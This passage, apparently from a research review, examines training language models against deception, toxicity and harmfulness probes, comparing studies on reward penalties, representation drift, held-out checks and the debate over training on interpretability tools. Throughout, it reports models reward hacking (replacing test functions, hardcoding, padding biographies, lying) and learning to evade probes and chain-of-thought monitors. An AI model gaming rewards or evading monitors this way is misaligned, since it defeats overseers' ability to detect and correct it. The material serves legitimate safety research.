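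One further run used the general deception probe with a low threshold. The probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all wrongly, because the model never started cheating. By step 400 it flagged almost nothing, and drift had lowered its scores by about 0.2. It caught 48% of stored cheating answers from other runs, down from 89% before training. Despite this decline, the training log would have looked excellent, because it would have shown no cheating and fewer flags over time.

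### When cheating still pays

The coding task has simple enough rewards to calculate when a penalty should work. A cheating answer earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor flags it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 plus 3 times the chance of solving the problem, minus 3 whenever the monitor flags it by mistake. By the time cheating usually took off, the model was solving about 35% of problems. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, the expected rewards are

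cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honesty pays better. More generally, let r be the monitor's recall (the share of cheating answers it flags), f its false-alarm rate, p the chance of solving the problem honestly, and λ the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing the tests. Honest attempts earn more when

λ(r − f) > 1 − p

With p = 0.35, the left side has to exceed 0.65. The 90% monitor reaches 0.8. On held-out answers from this task, the general deception probe caught 51% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the rest, which gives only 0.41. Cheating therefore earned more reward on average from the start, even if the model never learned to evade the probe. Some apparent evasion in failed runs may result from a penalty that was too small for the probe's recall.

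The inequality also suggests that easier problems help because honest attempts earn more reward when p is high, which leaves less to gain from cheating. Without a monitor, cheating took over in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on the standard problems. On problems that the model could already solve about half the time, it took over in 60% of runs, and about 70 steps later.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

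A real monitor tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. To measure how much this matters, Wong and colleagues built simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, leaving 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. No style of answer can exploit these random errors. The 70% and 90% versions suppressed cheating and preserved coding ability at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

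The 70% monitor is a particularly fair comparison for the deception probe, which was 76% accurate. The monitor catches 70% of cheating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so its r − f is 0.4, almost the same as the probe's. The two penalties therefore start with about the same incentive. A plausible reason for the difference is that the probe's recall falls as the model learns what the probe misses.

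The lie-detector experiments by Cundy and Gleave support this, since the models there could evade the detector only through their text. The simulated labels valued a missed lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the probe missed lies at random, the average value of lying would be

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

which falls below the value of telling the truth once recall exceeds one third. At a recall of 57%, lying would be worth 0.29 on average, so an honest model should easily win. Yet the GRPO model trained with that detector lied in 93% of its answers, because the probe's misses were not random.

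GRPO models lied most of the time when the detector's recall was below about 70%, but one trained with a detector at 95% recall lied 8% of the time. Cundy and Gleave suspect that at high recall the training data contain too few missed lies for the reward model to learn the pattern. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the same recall might not be enough for them.

The probe could still distinguish many of the missed lies from true answers. In the 93% case, nearly all the answers scored just below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above true answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. Training against a threshold doesn't push scores any lower once they are below it.

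DPO models also lied more often as recall fell, but without a sudden jump. If a model lied as often as the labels preferred lies, its rate would rise steadily from 5% with a perfect detector to 73% with none. The DPO models were much closer to that line than the GRPO models. They seem to have learned how often a lie was preferred without learning which lies the detector missed. A GRPO model gets feedback on several of its own answers to the same question, which makes it far easier to learn which lies go undetected. DPO offers this protection but usually improves a model less than reinforcement learning does.

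### How strong to make the penalty and the anchor

Cundy and Gleave also varied the strength β of the KL anchor in GRPO. When the detector's recall was about 68%, the trained model lied undetected about 90% of the time with β below 0.05, and stronger anchors reduced lying towards zero. At β = 0.001, the answers collapsed into a single evasive template. When recall was about 91%, β made much less difference. The anchor keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, so it can only help if the starting model is honest, as theirs was.

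This agrees with Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that stronger anchors favour honest models. Wong and colleagues kept β at 0.001 throughout, a value they chose for coding performance, so their experiments do not show how much of the evasion a stronger anchor would have prevented. The same β can exert different pressure when rewards and probability estimates differ.

They did vary the penalty. They divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps and called this ratio monitor reward dominance. The model cheated less in runs with a higher ratio (correlation −0.65). When penalties were small or infrequent, it learned to cheat without needing to evade the monitor. By the calculation above, halving the deception probe's penalty lowers λ(r − f) to 0.21, far below the required 0.65, while doubling the penalty gives 0.83.

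A dominant penalty has a drawback, because lowering the probe's score may then be the easiest way to improve the reward. Drift was somewhat larger in runs with higher dominance, but the correlation was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The benefit of a stronger penalty is therefore much better established than this drawback.

The clearest harm came from doubling a penalty proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems. Suppose every answer in a group fails the tests and the monitor wrongly flags most of them. A one-line program that doesn't attempt the problem and isn't flagged then has the highest reward in its group, so GRPO makes it more likely. Once most answers are like this, none earns the reward for passing the tests, and the model has little to learn from. Runs that collapsed in this way under a probe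 penalty had an average drift of −0.62. Only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, a few of them for other reasons.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that a stronger penalty produced honest models without lowering their pass rate. Most honest attempts at the harder problems fail, so a false alarm from the probe can easily determine which failed attempt GRPO reinforces.

### Proportional penalties, thresholds and dropped answers

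Wong and colleagues tried three ways of using the score. A proportional penalty multiplies it by a fixed amount. A thresholded penalty subtracts the full amount from every flagged answer and nothing from the others. The third method drops flagged answers from training altogether. With a maximum penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.48, they treat four answers as follows:

| Probe score | Proportional penalty | Thresholded penalty | Dropping |
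|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.7 | 3 | dropped |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 3 | dropped |
| 0.40 | 1.2 | 0 | kept |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0 | kept |

Under the proportional penalty, an answer gains 0.9 by scoring 0.10 instead of 0.40, even though neither score would raise a flag. The pressure to lower the score never stops. The thresholded penalty makes no distinction between those two answers, but it strongly favours 0.40 over 0.50. Dropping never compares a flagged answer with an unflagged one, because flagged answers affect neither the group's average reward nor the policy gradient. (The KL anchor still applies to them.)

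The results broadly follow this order. The proportional and heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often but caused most of the collapses. Dropping flagged answers prevented representation drift entirely when the monitor was a probe. It did not prevent evasion through text, because a cheating answer that the probe missed stayed in the group and earned the full reward.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every answer that met their definition of cheating, the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The definition covered only answers that replaced the test function without solving the problem. Answers that replaced the function and also contained a correct solution stayed in, as did failed attempts to replace it. Training rewarded the answers with correct solutions, which made replacing the function more common, and no penalty discouraged it. A developer who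 drops answers therefore needs a monitor that also catches harmless-looking forms of the unwanted behaviour.

Dropping answers also shrinks the batch. In Wong, Engels and Nanda's earlier *Steering RL Training* (2025), one run dropped more than half of its answers as the probe's accuracy fell. Correct answers were rare, so the few cheating answers left in the batch earned most of the reward, and cheating became the dominant behaviour within a few steps.

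In that earlier work, penalties did better than dropping. With a linear probe trained on examples from the task, none of the three penalised runs ended in cheating, while one of three did when the same probe was used for dropping. The penalty also did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. The later experiments reversed both results for a probe trained on general deception. Three runs per setting are too few to say much about either comparison, but a probe trained on the task itself also did well in the larger study.

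### Sycophantic doctors and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to raise recall and replaced some hard examples with easier ones. When the monitor was a probe, they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. When it was a language model judge, they kept the penalty and used a more capable judge.

In the medical task, Qwen3-4B answers patients' questions that end by suggesting a diagnosis, and the suggestion is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient but not the reference. The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The redesigned version reduced it by 22.4 percentage points relative to training without a monitor, to the level of models trained without the loophole, but lowered medical accuracy by 1.2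 points. The redesigned judge did about as well, reducing sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

The probe achieved this despite being a poor classifier, with an AUROC of 0.65 on this task. Lowering its threshold raised its recall from 18% to 75%, but also its false-alarm rate from 10% to 48%. Used as a penalty at the lower threshold, it would have penalised almost half of the acceptable answers. Filtering out those answers only wastes data, which may be why the probe was still useful as a filter.

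In the biography task, a model writes a paragraph about a famous person and is scored on correctness, detail and quality. The loophole is that detail counts double, which rewards the model for adding facts whether or not they are true. Without a monitor, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and the correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The redesigned judge cut the share of padded, inaccurate biographies by 86.2 percentage points, and the correctness score ended at 0.32. The redesigned probe cut the share by only 9 points and left the correctness score at 0.11.

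The hallucination probe had caught 68% of the bad biographies in a labelled set, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training. In this case, using the easier examples and dropping flagged answers made the result slightly worse. The filter can't cause drift, but when it misses most of the bad answers, they stay in the group with their full reward.

The two tasks show that better design can help, but they do not cleanly test a monitor built without knowledge of the problem. Wong and colleagues chose the thresholds using labelled answers from the same tasks, including answers from models that had already learned the bad behaviour.

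### Whether the penalty causes drift

Taufeeque and colleagues found large drift even without a probe penalty. As models learned to hardcode results, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A probe with an AUROC of 0.38 usually ranks hardcoded answers as more honest than honest ones. A new probe fitted on examples from the task still separated hardcoded from honest answers perfectly, so the information remained linearly readable.

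After training, the models also said more often that hardcoding was acceptable, in 45–65% of responses compared with 10–40% before. Adding a probe penalty did not increase this shift. Training may have taught the models to treat hardcoding as legitimate, in which case a deception probe would detect less because the models would no longer represent their behaviour as deceptive.

Ordinary training can also weaken a probe by changing the text the model writes. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), from Aether Research, trained Qwen3-8B on the same hardcoding task. The probes read its answers through a frozen copy of the model, which rules out representation drift. Even without a penalty, most of the monitors became slightly worse at separating cheating from honest answers. A developer should therefore compare a penalised model with one trained on the same task without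 the penalty, as well as with the starting model.

Wong and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a reward penalty is enough to cause drift. Their best evidence is that drift was greatest at the layer they penalised. They fitted probes at five layers on the same data but used only the layer 22 probe for the penalty. After training, scores had fallen sharply at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, had barely changed at layer 9, and had risen slightly at layers 27 and 35. There is no obvious reason why a general change in how the model represents cheating would centre on the penalised layer. Drift also occurred in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so learning to cheat cannot be its only cause.

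Other parts of the evidence are less decisive. Drift appeared only after cheating had become common, so it could also be a side effect of learning to cheat. The runs that dropped flagged answers learned to cheat without drifting, but the probe already scored their cheating answers near zero, so those scores had little room to fall. Wong and colleagues give no drift figures for the same task without a monitor, a comparison that Taufeeque and colleagues made.

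The absence of a direct gradient does not settle the question either, because training can still select for lower scores indirectly. How strong this selection is depends on the task, and the set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Taufeeque and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Fel and colleagues, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | four models | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Honest alternative | solve a problem with a visible test | solve a hard problem, 20% success at first | solve a number puzzle, 96–98% success after training |
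| Probe | deception probes | attention-based deception probe | linear direction for cheating on the task |
| Measure of drift | AUROC | change in average score | balanced accuracy on fixed text |
| Drift under a reward penalty | no larger than without one | −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 |

The measures can give conflicting results even for the same model. A uniform fall in scores leaves AUROC unchanged, and a probe can lose most of its AUROC while its average score stays the same.

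Fel and colleagues conclude that the original probe mostly still works after detached training, though with some drift. Their Countdown results suggest that much of the drift there was unrelated to the penalty, because the probe lost about as much accuracy when a separate model scored the rollouts, a setup in which changed activations could not have improved the reward.

Both kinds of drift are probably real. Reinforcement learning can change what a model treats as deceptive, whether or not the reward includes a probe. A probe penalty seems to add to this drift when honest success is rare and the probe raises many false alarms, because lowering the probe score is then one of the few reliable ways to increase the reward. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' representations shifted when the probe was the main part of the reward. In the easier Countdown puzzle, an honest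 approach nearly always worked, so the penalty would have had less effect once the model found it.

A direct test would be to train the same model on one task with and without the penalty, using the same seeds, and measure drift at the penalised layer and at other layers. Varying problem difficulty and the strength of the KL anchor would then show whether the disagreement comes from the task or the training settings.

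## Checking the model afterwards, and whether to train on probes at all

Studies that train a model in the same way can reach different conclusions about whether it remains monitorable if they test it with different probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* bases the claim in its title on probes refitted after training, which still detected harmfulness. When Fel and colleagues repeated the training, they also applied the original probe, which had lost most of its advantage over guessing. Both findings are correct, but a developer whose monitor is already running needs the second, because that monitor uses the original probe.

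### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much of the original monitor the tester may change:

| Level | Monitor | Kept from the original monitor | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | direction, probe type, layer, model | If it fails, the monitor already in use has stopped working |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe | probe type, layer, model | If it works where level 1 fails, the concept has moved to another direction |
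| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe | layer, model | If it works where levels 1 and 2 fail, the concept is in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | model | If it works where levels 1 to 3 fail, the concept is still readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | Another model that reads the text | nothing | Bad behaviour that shows in the text, whatever has happened to the activations |

At levels 1 to 3, the probe reads the layer where training applied its pressure. If training used an erasure method, the probe has to read the activations after the erasure step, because the concept may be intact just before that step.

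We can learn more by comparing the levels than from any single test. In the harmfulness runs, level 1 failed and level 2 worked, so the concept had moved but was still linear. When LEACE erased background information midway through the Waterbirds encoder, levels 1 and 2 failed and level 3 worked. With the Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer, all three failed, as they would if the encoder had stopped representing the background there. In the sycophancy run, the original direction became only slightly less accurate, so the result falls between levels 1 and 2.

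A good AUROC at level 1 doesn't guarantee a working monitor either, because all the scores may have shifted relative to the threshold. A developer therefore has to test the original probe at the threshold in use.

Levels 4 and 5 can succeed for uninteresting reasons. A request for a bomb recipe contains the word "bomb", so a probe on one of the first layers will probably detect it whatever training has done to later layers. Success at level 4 means more for a concept the model has to work out, such as whether it is about to deceive the user. At level 5, a separate model reads the input or output, so success reveals nothing about the trained model's activations. The separate model may also miss a lie if it lacks the relevant information. But level 5 is the only level at which a change in the trained model's activations can't make the same text look harmless.

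### What a refitted probe needs

A refitted probe needs correct labels from a source other than the probe being tested. Suppose a judge that reads a model's answers recognises 60% of its lies and misses the rest because the model phrases them as expert opinion. The judge labels the missed lies as honest, so a probe fitted on its labels learns to give expert-sounding lies a low score. This probe may still have an AUROC near 1 when tested against more labels from the same judge.

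People can check labels for toxicity or harmfulness by reading the text. To label deception, they also have to know what the model believed. For a hidden goal, they may have no confirmed examples.

The text also has to be representative, and successful training makes representative text harder to collect. If a model cheats in one answer out of a thousand, it has to write about 500,000 answers to produce 500 examples of cheating, and someone has to find them. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by having the trained models read stored text. They used 1,000 held-out BeaverTails answers for harmfulness and the starting model's rollouts for Countdown. But the trained model might never write such text, and its remaining failures may look quite different.

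A successful refit also doesn't show that a probe will catch cases nobody has labelled. In Taufeeque and colleagues' hardcoding task, general deception probes did badly even when fitted on the trained model, while a probe fitted on examples of hardcoding worked perfectly. The on-task probe restores detection of a known form of cheating, but a working general probe would have been more valuable because it might have caught forms the developer had not thought of.

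Refitting the probe also does not fix the monitor already in use, which may keep missing bad behaviour or raising false alarms until the developer replaces it.

### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz compared original, held-out and refitted probes in the same runs. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, without alignment training, because the version trained to follow instructions hardly ever gave toxic answers. The prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled which responses were toxic.

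Each probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over a response, fitted on its own set of 500 responses. Wehner and Fritz tried all 34 layers and chose layer 20. They kept two probes out of training and fitted two more from scratch on the trained model.

For DPO, either the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes chose the preferred and rejected answers. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments, with or without a penalty from frozen probes. The intended use is to learn the information in an unfiltered dataset without picking up its tone. The starting model gave toxic answers to 22% or 23% of the test prompts. The last three columns show AUROC:

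| Training | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

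Surprisingly, DPO damaged the probes most when the preference labels came from a text classifier rather than a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to tell preferred from rejected answers, so training on a probe's labels helps preserve the features that the probe uses, while training on the classifier's labels does not. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, gradients flow through the probe, so the model can learn to evade it directly.

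The account of supervised fine-tuning agrees with later work on attached scores, but the account of DPO is less convincing. In DPO, the model is trained only on the resulting pairs, not on the probe's score, and the text classifier's pairs also require it to separate toxic answers from harmless ones. Fel and colleagues later ran DPO on harmfulness with pairs chosen by a judge that read only the text. After training, the original probe's AUROC was 0.86 on Mistral and 0.87 on Llama, compared with 0.87 before. So DPO on pairs chosen without a probe doesn't generally damage probes.

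Chance may explain much of the difference. Wehner and Fritz ran each setting with one seed and warn that the results are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, and the model trained with the text classifier gave only 11 toxic answers. If the AUROCs come from the same answers, a value of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap between 0.866 and 0.938 could easily be due to chance.

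The supervised results have a different weakness. The probes stayed accurate in the main runs, but the penalty had little visible effect on what the model wrote. The drop from 38% to 35% is three answers out of a hundred. When Wehner and Fritz increased the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000, the toxicity rate showed no steady trend. With the scores of ten probes averaged, for example, it went from 36% to 42%, 39% and 38%.

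The experiment shows that toxicity remained linearly readable after both kinds of probe-based training. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the DPO models stopped forming toxic content internally or still form it but write something else.

### Ensembles and held-out probes

Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can refit a probe. That is reasonable if the developer only wants to know whether the concept is still readable. But a held-out probe already exists, needs no new labels, and can serve as the new monitor if it still works.

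How likely a held-out probe is to keep working depends on how much it shares with the probes used in training. The ten probes that Wehner and Fritz compared had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so they seem largely independent. Suppose every weight vector has length 1 and training moves the activations 4 units against one probe's direction. That probe's score falls by 4, while the score of a held-out probe with the average similarity to it falls by only 4 × 0.25 = 1.

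Now suppose training pushes equally against ten such probes. For each unit of movement against every one of the ten directions, a training probe's score falls by

1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25

and a held-out probe's by

10 × 0.25 = 2.5

When each training probe's score has fallen by 4, the held-out probe's score has fallen by about 3.1. The differences between the ten directions mostly cancel out, while their shared component adds up. The held-out probe also has this component, so a larger ensemble can make held-out probes of the same kind less independent.

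The supervised runs fit this pattern. Compared with no penalty, training against one probe lowered its AUROC by 0.032 and that of the held-out probes by 0.010. With ten probes, the drops were 0.016 and 0.014 respectively. These differences are too small to prove anything, and the calculation concerns scores rather than AUROC.

Later experiments also give little reason to add more probes of the same kind. In the Zurich and Tübingen runs, frozen sets of 16 probes failed much as single probes did. In Wolf and colleagues' exercise-writing runs, a second probe trained on the first one's mistakes helped much more than an ordinary second probe. Extra probes are useful when they make different mistakes, which a low cosine similarity between their weights doesn't guarantee.

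A held-out probe at another layer would have helped under Wong and colleagues' reward penalties, because drift was concentrated around the penalised layer. It would have been a poor safeguard under attached training, which damaged the original probes at many layers.

A held-out probe can also get worse when training includes no probe penalty, as general deception probes did in the hardcoding runs of Taufeeque and colleagues. A drop in its accuracy is therefore evidence of evasion only if it is larger than the drop in a comparison run without the penalty.

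### The dispute over training on probes

The best-known argument against this kind of training is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Developers use interpretability tools to find out how a model produces its outputs, and Mowshowitz argues that they should train only on the outputs. If they train on the tools' findings, the model learns to defeat the tools, and developers can no longer see its reasoning where they most need to.

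The post's evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in this reasoning. Early in training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. Later, the penalised model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

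Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect uses of a monitor. If developers fix only the flaws in a training task that the monitor helped them find, they may leave the model with those the monitor misses. OpenAI raised the same possibility but had not seen it happen.

Probe experiments support part of Mowshowitz's argument. Training with the probe attached stopped the original harmfulness probe from working, and when the probe was frozen, the harmful behaviour also continued, as he predicts.

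But the damage was mostly limited to the original probes. Refitted linear probes still worked, and the original probe stayed fairly accurate when its score was used only as a reward. In several experiments the behaviour itself improved, according to judges not used in training. A new probe can also find a concept that has moved to another direction, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor can't recover plans that the model has stopped writing down.

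Training only on outputs doesn't protect a probe either, since ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also cause drift. Fel and colleagues make the related point that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for keeping its written reasoning legible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more careful version of the argument in 2022, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes beside Mowshowitz's. He wrote that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The experiments found both effects, in proportions that depended on the method, the probe and how easily the model could earn its reward honestly.

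#### Changing the design

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts Mowshowitz's argument for ordinary language models. Steven Byrnes allows one exception, for tools good enough to detect any problematic thought, but considers such tools unlikely. It defends the training for the brain-like design described earlier, in which reward does not directly update the beliefs that the tool reads.

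Byrnes uses human compassion as an example. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward signal. If the reward signal could change the belief directly, the easiest way to feel better would be to believe the friend was fine.

Scoring text with a frozen copy is the closest equivalent to Byrnes's tool that has been tested in a language model, because reward can't change the network that the probe reads. The original probe still largely worked after training, but long runs found useless text that scored well. Both results agree with Byrnes. The comparison is limited, because Byrnes's tool would read what the acting system believes, while a frozen copy can score only the text that the trained model writes.

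#### Treating it as an empirical question

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers routinely train on a model's answers, and Nanda sees no reason in principle why they shouldn't also train on its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether the benefits outweigh the damage to monitoring. Nanda supports doing this research but leaves open whether companies should use the methods on their most advanced models.

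Later experiments have answered some of the questions Nanda raised early in 2026. Nanda asked whether a new probe would still work after a model had been trained against a frozen one, and in the harmfulness runs of Fel and colleagues it did. Nanda also asked how much harder a probe is to break without gradients through its score. On Countdown, the original probe stayed fairly accurate without those gradients but ended close to chance with them. It is still unclear whether training against a probe also damages very different tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

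Nanda was more worried about refitting a probe every hundred steps or so, because this puts pressure on the model to become hard for any probe to read. Fel and colleagues trained a small network under repeated erasure, and it became unreadable to linear probes. Their language models stayed readable even with a new probe after every update, but most of those runs were short.

The main objection to relying on such experiments is that companies have an incentive to use a method that makes reward hacking disappear from their tests, and may not wait for proof that the hacking has stopped. Finding no evidence of evasion provides little assurance if nobody has a monitor that could have detected it.

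#### Keeping some checks out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, doesn't see a strong reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on reasoning. He proposes a condition that both sides could accept, which is that developers should keep at least one test, and preferably several, that they never train on, and should not train on anything similar.

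An invented example shows why similarity matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that training has reformed a model and a 30% chance that it has taught the model to evade the probe. The training probe is silent in both cases, so its silence is no evidence either way. A held-out check flags 80% of evading models and 5% of reformed ones. If it too is silent, the chance that the model has reformed rises to

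0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92%

If the held-out check is so similar to the training probe that it flags only 20% of evading models, the figure is about 73%, hardly better than before the test.

The evidence suggests choosing a held-out check that suits the training method. An attached score puts pressure on activations, so probes at many layers can fail together, while a judge that reads the answers still works. In the runs with frozen harmfulness probes, such a judge still detected harm after the probe had stopped detecting it. A detached score puts pressure mostly on the text. Some of the models that Taufeeque and colleagues trained wrote justifications for their shortcuts, which lowered the probe's score and might also persuade a reader. Kokotajlo considers chain of thought the best candidate for a held-out check, but applying a probe penalty to text that includes it could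 make it less reliable.

Checks also have to cover more than the bad behaviour. In the long frozen-copy runs, the judge and the original probe both correctly showed little harm, but the models had become much less useful. This was clear only from a count of the safe questions they answered.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than Kokotajlo and tentatively favours training on some monitors, perhaps many, if they are strong and varied enough. It also accepts that a monitor is much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on it. Cundy and Gleave's experiments give decent support for using strong monitors, since lie detectors with high recall produced honest models. There is less evidence for the value of variety, because the ensembles tested so far mostly contained probes of the same kind.

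A held-out check loses its value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose every run produces an evading model and the check misses 20% of them. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer who keeps a passing model has selected one that evades the check, even though the check was never used to compute gradients.

Fel and colleagues respond to the call for a ban by arguing that the failures they found follow from the training objective, and that the forms of re-encoding they studied can be detected at the matching level. This is a good argument for more research, though it comes from a company that sells interpretability tools. It covers only the failures they know about, and they needed labelled examples to detect those. They acknowledge that other forms may exist, and that a method that looks safe in a short run may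 fail in a longer one. They tested original probes on language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and leave open whether the results hold for the largest models.
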